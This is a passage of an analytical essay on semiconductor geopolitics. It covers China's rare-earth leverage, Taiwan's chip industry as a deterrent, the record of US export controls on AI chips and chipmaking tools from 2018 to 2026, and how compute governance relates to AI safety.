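Yttrium, a rare earth used in making chips and aircraft, shows how this leverage works. China restricted supplies to Japan, and in October 2026 Japan warned that its companies were months from running out. The restrictions hurt Japanese firms that supply American makers of chip equipment and aircraft, although the United States was not the target. In this respect, yttrium is more like oil than chips are, because manufacturers use up their stocks and then have to stop production.

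China has not used all the leverage it has. The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026) reports that shortly after the summit, China extended a pause on export curbs for gallium, germanium and antimony, three other materials important to electronics. China also kept the option of retaliating against new American chip rules.

Miller is confident in America's choke points but does not predict an easy win. One Nvidia Vera Rubin server has 1.3 million components, so the effects of any disruption are hard to foresee, and he does not know which political system could better withstand them. He adds that negotiations fail when two sides disagree about their relative strength, and that only a real test can settle that disagreement.

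Miller ends the column by returning to oil, which in past decades kept countries uncomfortably dependent on one another and turned shipping routes into places of conflict. China already spent more on importing chips than oil when he wrote the book, and he now expects it to spend more than twice as much. This spending is an imperfect measure of China's vulnerability, because many of the chips are re-exported inside phones and computers, and rising prices can increase spending even if China imports no more chips.

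### The silicon shield

Another argument is that the world's dependence on Taiwan's chips protects the island from invasion. Supporters call this the "silicon shield". They reason that an attack would cut China off from chips its own economy needs, and that other countries, above all the United States, would have a strong reason to defend Taiwan.

Miller writes that a single missile strike on TSMC's most advanced fab could cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He estimates that if all of Taiwan's fabs stopped, the world would produce 37 per cent less computing power the following year and would need at least five years to rebuild the lost capacity. Existing data centres would keep running, but he told William Blair that smartphone production would fall close to zero and that manufacturing would suffer its worst decline since the Great Depression.

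Miller doubts that such costs alone would prevent a war. When EconoFact asked whether China would be hurting itself by invading Taiwan, he said yes "in pure economic terms". But he said the events of 2022, when Russia invaded Ukraine, had shown that autocratic leaders do not always try to maximise economic output. He worried that Xi had come to care more about national pride and geopolitical influence. Economic costs could still delay an attack or add to military deterrence.

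The shield may also weaken. Miller told William Blair that TSMC's factories abroad reassure American and Japanese customers but make people in Taiwan fear for their most important industry. The more chips other countries can make, the less they lose if Taiwan's fabs stop. American export controls have a similar effect on China, which would lose less if the fabs were destroyed because it already cannot buy their best chips.

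Some American strategists have considered destroying Taiwan's fabs. Kumar says a US Army journal has advocated bombing them if China invades, and compares the idea to Britain's attack on the French fleet in 1940, which kept the ships out of German hands. The threat may do little to deter China's leaders if they want Taiwan for reasons older than its chips, as Miller suggests. Carrying it out would also deprive Taiwan and the United States of the chips they were trying to protect.

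## Can control of chips be used against a rival?

Miller's third premise is that whoever controls the choke points can deny computing power to a rival. The United States has been trying to do this to China since 2018, so the premise can be tested against that record. The attempt could fail if China gets the chips by another route, learns to make them, or manages well enough without them.

### Did the book shape the policy?

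In *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Miller dates the present campaign to 2018, when Washington began urging the Dutch government to block the sale of an EUV machine to SMIC, China's leading chipmaker. In May 2019 the US Commerce Department put the Chinese telecoms company Huawei on its Entity List, so American firms needed a licence to supply it. Huawei could still order chips from TSMC, so in 2020 the department extended its rules to chips that foreign companies made for Huawei with American tools or software. TSMC then stopped taking Huawei's orders. Washington could block a sale between two Asian companies because TSMC cannot run its fabs without American machines.

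In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced chips. Earlier governments had been content to stay a couple of generations ahead. *Chip War* came out on 4 October, and the Commerce Department announced its controls on AI chips and chipmaking tools on 7 October.

The book cannot have caused those controls, because rules of that complexity take months to draft. Earlier policy influenced the book instead, since Miller's closing chapters describe the campaign against Huawei. His influence is easier to find in the later debate, where many people adopted his explanation of the policy, than in the policy itself. In Noahpinion's *Chris Miller, historian and author of "Chip War"*, a 2023 interview, the economics writer Noah Smith remarks that Miller had been in high demand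 to explain the controls. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right* (2026) quotes Miller's explanation of the 2022 decision.

Miller attributes the rule to officials' interest in research on scaling laws, the observation that AI models improve predictably when developers train them with more computing power. If the pattern held, a country without the best chips would struggle to build the best AI. He calls this "the real cause" in the passage that Brookings quotes. In 2023 he had given Noahpinion different reasons: officials feared for Taiwan over the coming decade, Chinese firms such as the memory maker YMTC were advancing with imported tools, and the threat of sanctions had just failed to deter Russia, which weakened the case for holding controls in reserve. The two accounts are compatible, because he also mentioned military uses of AI in 2023.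 He emphasized AI more after ChatGPT had made it a popular topic, but the design of the rule supports that later account.

### How the controls work

The 2022 rule scores a chip by multiplying its speed by the length of the numbers it handles:

score = trillions of operations per second × bits per operation

Nvidia's A100, then a standard AI chip, can do 624 trillion eight-bit operations a second, so it scores 624 × 8 = 4,992, above the limit of 4,800. At first a chip needed a licence only if it could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more, because training a large model means linking thousands of chips. Nvidia responded with the A800, much the same chip with a slower link. In October 2023 the department dropped the link test and began to measure performance relative to chip area. Nvidia then designed the H20 to fit under the new limits. *Computing Power and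 the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) points out that the rules target data centres and largely spare consumer devices such as gaming computers.

The rule also restricts the tools and software for advanced chipmaking, because limits on chips alone would have left China free to buy machines and make its own chips. It also stops Americans from helping advanced Chinese fabs without a licence. Japan and the Netherlands soon adopted similar controls. Their cooperation was essential, since Tokyo Electron and ASML could otherwise have taken the sales that American toolmakers gave up.

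Chipmaking tools are far easier to police than chips, since a smuggler can carry AI chips in a suitcase. Miller told Noahpinion that only dozens of the most advanced lithography machines are made each year, that moving each one takes several aircraft, and that ASML's staff help run them.

### Selling chips, then closing a loophole

In December 2025 Donald Trump decided to let Nvidia sell China the H200. The chip's performance score is about 15,800, more than three times the 2022 limit. According to Brookings, the conditions were that China could buy at most half the volume sold to American customers, sellers had to check for military users, and the US government would take 25 per cent of the price.

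Days earlier Miller had told the Senate that large-scale sales of advanced chips would undermine America's "commanding lead in computing power". He returned to the subject in a Washington Post article, *Trump wants to sell Nvidia chips to China* (Miller, 2025). According to his speakers' agency's summary, he argued that a growing part of America's AI industry saw unrestricted sales as a threat to its business. Microsoft, Amazon and Anthropic had backed a bill to limit exports, partly because they feared Chinese cloud companies with the same chips.

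By June 2026 American regulators had approved some chip sales to China, but Chinese authorities had not let the country's AI companies buy the chips, according to Brookings' *Ball game's over* (2026).

Chinese companies could also rent Nvidia chips in data centres abroad and train models on them remotely, without any chip entering China. An interim rule closed much of this gap on 19 November 2026. It requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It also requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many American-owned buyers. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs export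 controls, presented the rule in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) as a way to bring remote use into line with physical shipments.

Controls on remote access may be hard to enforce because an inspector can count the chips in a building, but the customer using them may be a shell company. Council on Foreign Relations' *The Spillover* describes enforcement as an open question. McQue (2026), in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*, names Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of selling this kind of access.

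### What the controls have achieved

In July 2025 Miller judged the controls by China's chipmaking, the quality of its AI models, and its share of the world's AI infrastructure (the chips and servers in data centres).

Miller found that the controls had their largest effect on chipmaking. Without them, he argued in AI Frontiers, SMIC would have received an EUV machine in 2019, bought many more, and probably become the largest maker of advanced AI chips after TSMC. With the controls in place, the US commerce secretary expected Huawei to produce only 200,000 AI chips in 2025, whereas China had legally imported about a million weakened Nvidia chips in 2024. It is hard to dispute that the controls held SMIC back, but how far it would have got without them is a guess, since Miller's own account of know-how implies that having the machine is not enough.

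Estimates for 2026 put China even further behind. In December 2025 Miller cited a median forecast that China's capacity for chips below 7 nanometres would be under 5 per cent of the West's in both 2026 and 2027. David Feith, a former Trump administration official, told Congress in June 2026 that Huawei's chips would supply about 1 to 2 per cent as much AI computing power as American chips that year. Feith's figure is lower partly because it accounts for the power of each chip as well as the number of chips. Both figures come from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, so they are not independent of each other.

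The controls did much less to hold back Chinese models. When asked in 2025 whether the controls had limited those models' capabilities, Miller said "not really", because Chinese and American models scored about equally on standard tests. In February 2026 Brookings reported that GLM-5, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu, was similar to leading American products in coding ability and relied entirely on Chinese chips. In late 2026 the best Chinese models were some months behind the best American ones, a small gap compared with the one in chips.

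DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, had to restrict access to its R1 model in early 2025, presumably because it lacked the chips to run the model for everyone who wanted to use it. Its founder had said the year before that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem", not money. Yet Miller also cites reports that up to 80 per cent of China's AI chips may have been sitting idle, many of them in badly run data centres belonging to state-owned firms. He suggests, on what he admits is weak evidence, that the controls led some of these firms to buy chips for political reasons.

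Miller found only one announced deal to install Huawei's AI chips abroad, for 3,000 chips in Malaysia, and the Malaysian government later retracted it. In December 2025 he still saw little sign of Chinese chips spreading abroad. In June 2026 Brookings judged that American companies still had the advantage in world markets for AI and chips, though they were losing the Chinese market. The controls plausibly explain much of this, since Huawei can hardly export chips while its customers in China are waiting for them.

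China's lower spending on AI may also explain some of the gap. In June 2026 Miller remarked that China had underspent on AI. The next month, Caixin Global's commentary *America Risks an AI Bubble While China Risks Falling Behind* (2026) described Chinese investment as sputtering, while AI spending accounted for nearly half of American economic growth in the first quarter. If Chinese companies would have bought fewer chips anyway, the controls explain less of America's lead. But the controls could have caused some of the underspending, because a company has less reason to build a data centre that it cannot fill with good chips.

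### Leaks, substitutes and lost sales

In *Whack-a-Chip*, Gupta, Walker and Reddie (2024) argue that hardware controls are futile. They examined code that the Chinese company Tencent published for its AI models. Tencent openly reported using restricted A100 and H100 chips for some projects, and the settings in its code suggested that it ran data-centre chips on its own premises. It trained its large language model, Hunyuan-Large, on H20s, which were legal at the time. It did so partly by using less precise numbers, which take less memory, and by splitting the model across many chips.

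The H20 example shows that the export limits were weak more than that chips got around them, and a government can tighten limits. Export controls are less able to counter better software. Published techniques also help American companies, so if a technique doubles what every chip can do, the ratio of computing power between the two countries stays the same. America therefore keeps its lead in training the most capable models, but not its advantage in tasks such as guiding missiles, where a fixed amount of computing power is enough.

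Miller's statements about smuggling are hard to reconcile. In July 2025 he wrote that Huawei had used a shell company to obtain more than two million chips, several years' worth of its own production, from TSMC, and called this Huawei's largest source. In December he told the Senate that he saw no evidence of smuggling "at a scale that impacts the strategic balance". He may have meant that smugglers could not keep supplying the vast data centres now under construction. Even so, the two million chips helped keep China's main AI chipmaker in business while it developed alternatives.

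Other critics say that controls push China to do without American technology. Steinfeld (2025), in *Chips, China, and Choke Points*, calls the American measures "actively counterproductive" and warns that they could devastate the domestic chip industry. Miller replies that China's leaders were already pursuing self-sufficiency before the controls, since at least 2014. The Hoover Institution's *Jointly Deterring Beijing through Semiconductors* supports him on the date, citing the State Council's chip-industry guidelines of that year.

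The date shows what the government wanted, but not how companies behaved. Before the controls, a Chinese AI company had little reason to buy Huawei's chips instead of Nvidia's. Afterwards, Huawei had customers with no alternative, and their orders gave it the production experience that lowers costs. Miller said in 2023 that he had not seen anyone explain how controls might make China's policy more effective, and this is one way. The H200 episode fits both views. Beijing turned down chips that its companies wanted, which suggests that self-sufficiency is its own goal, but years of American restrictions had also given it good reason to distrust the supply.

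Controls on chipmaking tools matter because they limit how fast Huawei can meet the new demand. In 2023 Miller said American policy was in a "sweet spot", with China short of the tools to catch up but still spending billions on American chips. That balance depended on selling China chips weak enough to be safe but good enough to discourage substitutes. By 2026 Beijing was no longer willing to keep buying on those terms.

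The loss of sales has hurt less than critics of the policy at Nvidia predicted. *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, reports that makers of AI chips cannot keep up with demand. Nvidia can therefore sell elsewhere the chips it cannot sell in China. The lost sales would hurt more if demand fell. The shortage also helps toolmakers less, because nobody else will build the fabs that their Chinese customers have been building.

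The February 2026 Brookings commentary made a different case for loosening the controls. It argued that strict controls made sense if superintelligence, AI far better than people at every mental task, was a few years away, because a short delay could then decide everything. But it held that progress had "hit a wall", so the controls merely gave up a market. That premise is now out of date. Within months AI systems were settling famous open problems in mathematics and finishing software projects that would take a skilled person a day or more, though this does not prove that superintelligence is near. The commentary's other point, that Chinese companies build good models despite the controls, is still valid.

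Wessner (2026), in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*, concludes that controls can delay China but cannot secure lasting American leadership, which also needs investment at home. Most of this evidence fits that conclusion, and Miller's premise holds in this limited form. The United States can make computing power scarcer and more expensive for China, particularly by withholding chipmaking tools, but has not been able to deny China competitive AI.

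### The same premise in AI governance

Compute governance means steering or limiting AI development by tracking or restricting the chips it needs. Like export controls, it depends on the fact that only a few companies can make advanced chips. Sastry and colleagues describe four properties that make chips easier to govern than the other ingredients of AI.

Chips are detectable. A supercomputer with 20,000 of Nvidia's H100s draws more than 25 megawatts, before cooling, and occupies a building that satellites can see. They are excludable, because whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, whereas anyone can copy a published algorithm. They are also quantifiable. In October 2023 Biden ordered companies to report any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and a regulator can work out how long a known set of chips would need to reach that figure. If each H100 performs about 10¹⁵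 operations a second and the company gets 40 per cent of that in practice,

time = 10²⁶ / (20,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) ≈ 12.5 million seconds,

or about 145 days. Finally, the supply chain is concentrated, so a regulator could register chips at a handful of companies before they scatter around the world.

The paper cites *Chip War* on the development of EUV machines. It credits the central idea to earlier work, naming Tim Hwang, who wrote about computing power and AI in 2018, as among the first. It also cites a 2020 paper by Saif Khan and Carrick Flynn on keeping China dependent on democracies for advanced chips. Researchers had therefore made both the safety and strategic arguments before Miller's book appeared. The two discussions have since overlapped. Miller and Lennart Heim, one of the paper's lead authors, appeared together as early as 2023, and Lawfare lists a podcast with them on the geopolitics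 of AI.

### Denying chips and making AI safer

A government can keep chips from a rival without making AI any safer. The 2022 chip controls do not limit which models an American company may train. Biden's executive order at least required companies to tell the government about the largest models, but Trump revoked it in January 2025, while the chip controls stayed in force.

The aims can support each other, since a country with a long lead can afford to slow down and test its models. They conflict when safety depends on the rival's cooperation. If the United States and China agreed to cap the size of training runs, each would want proof that the other was complying. One proposal is to build a meter into every AI chip. Ansari (2026) reviews 20 such mechanisms in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* and finds that those a treaty would need most are the least developed. On-chip meters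 would take 18 months to four years to design and another four years to become widespread. They would also be of little use against a country that makes its own chips. Such a treaty therefore becomes harder to verify as China becomes more self-sufficient, and Sastry and colleagues note that one drawback of denying chips to a rival is that it gives the rival more reason to make its own.

Rented computing power shows the conflict most clearly. Someone who wants to deny China chips would see a Chinese company training a model in Malaysia as exploiting a loophole. But the arrangement is useful to someone worried about dangerous models, because the data centre's operator keeps records and can switch off the machines. Ansari reports that software has identified AI training among other kinds of computing with 95 per cent accuracy in cooperative data centres, though nobody has tested it properly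 against customers trying to hide what they are doing. The November 2026 rule may slow the Chinese company down, but if the company moves its work to Huawei chips inside China, no foreign regulator will be able to see what it trains.
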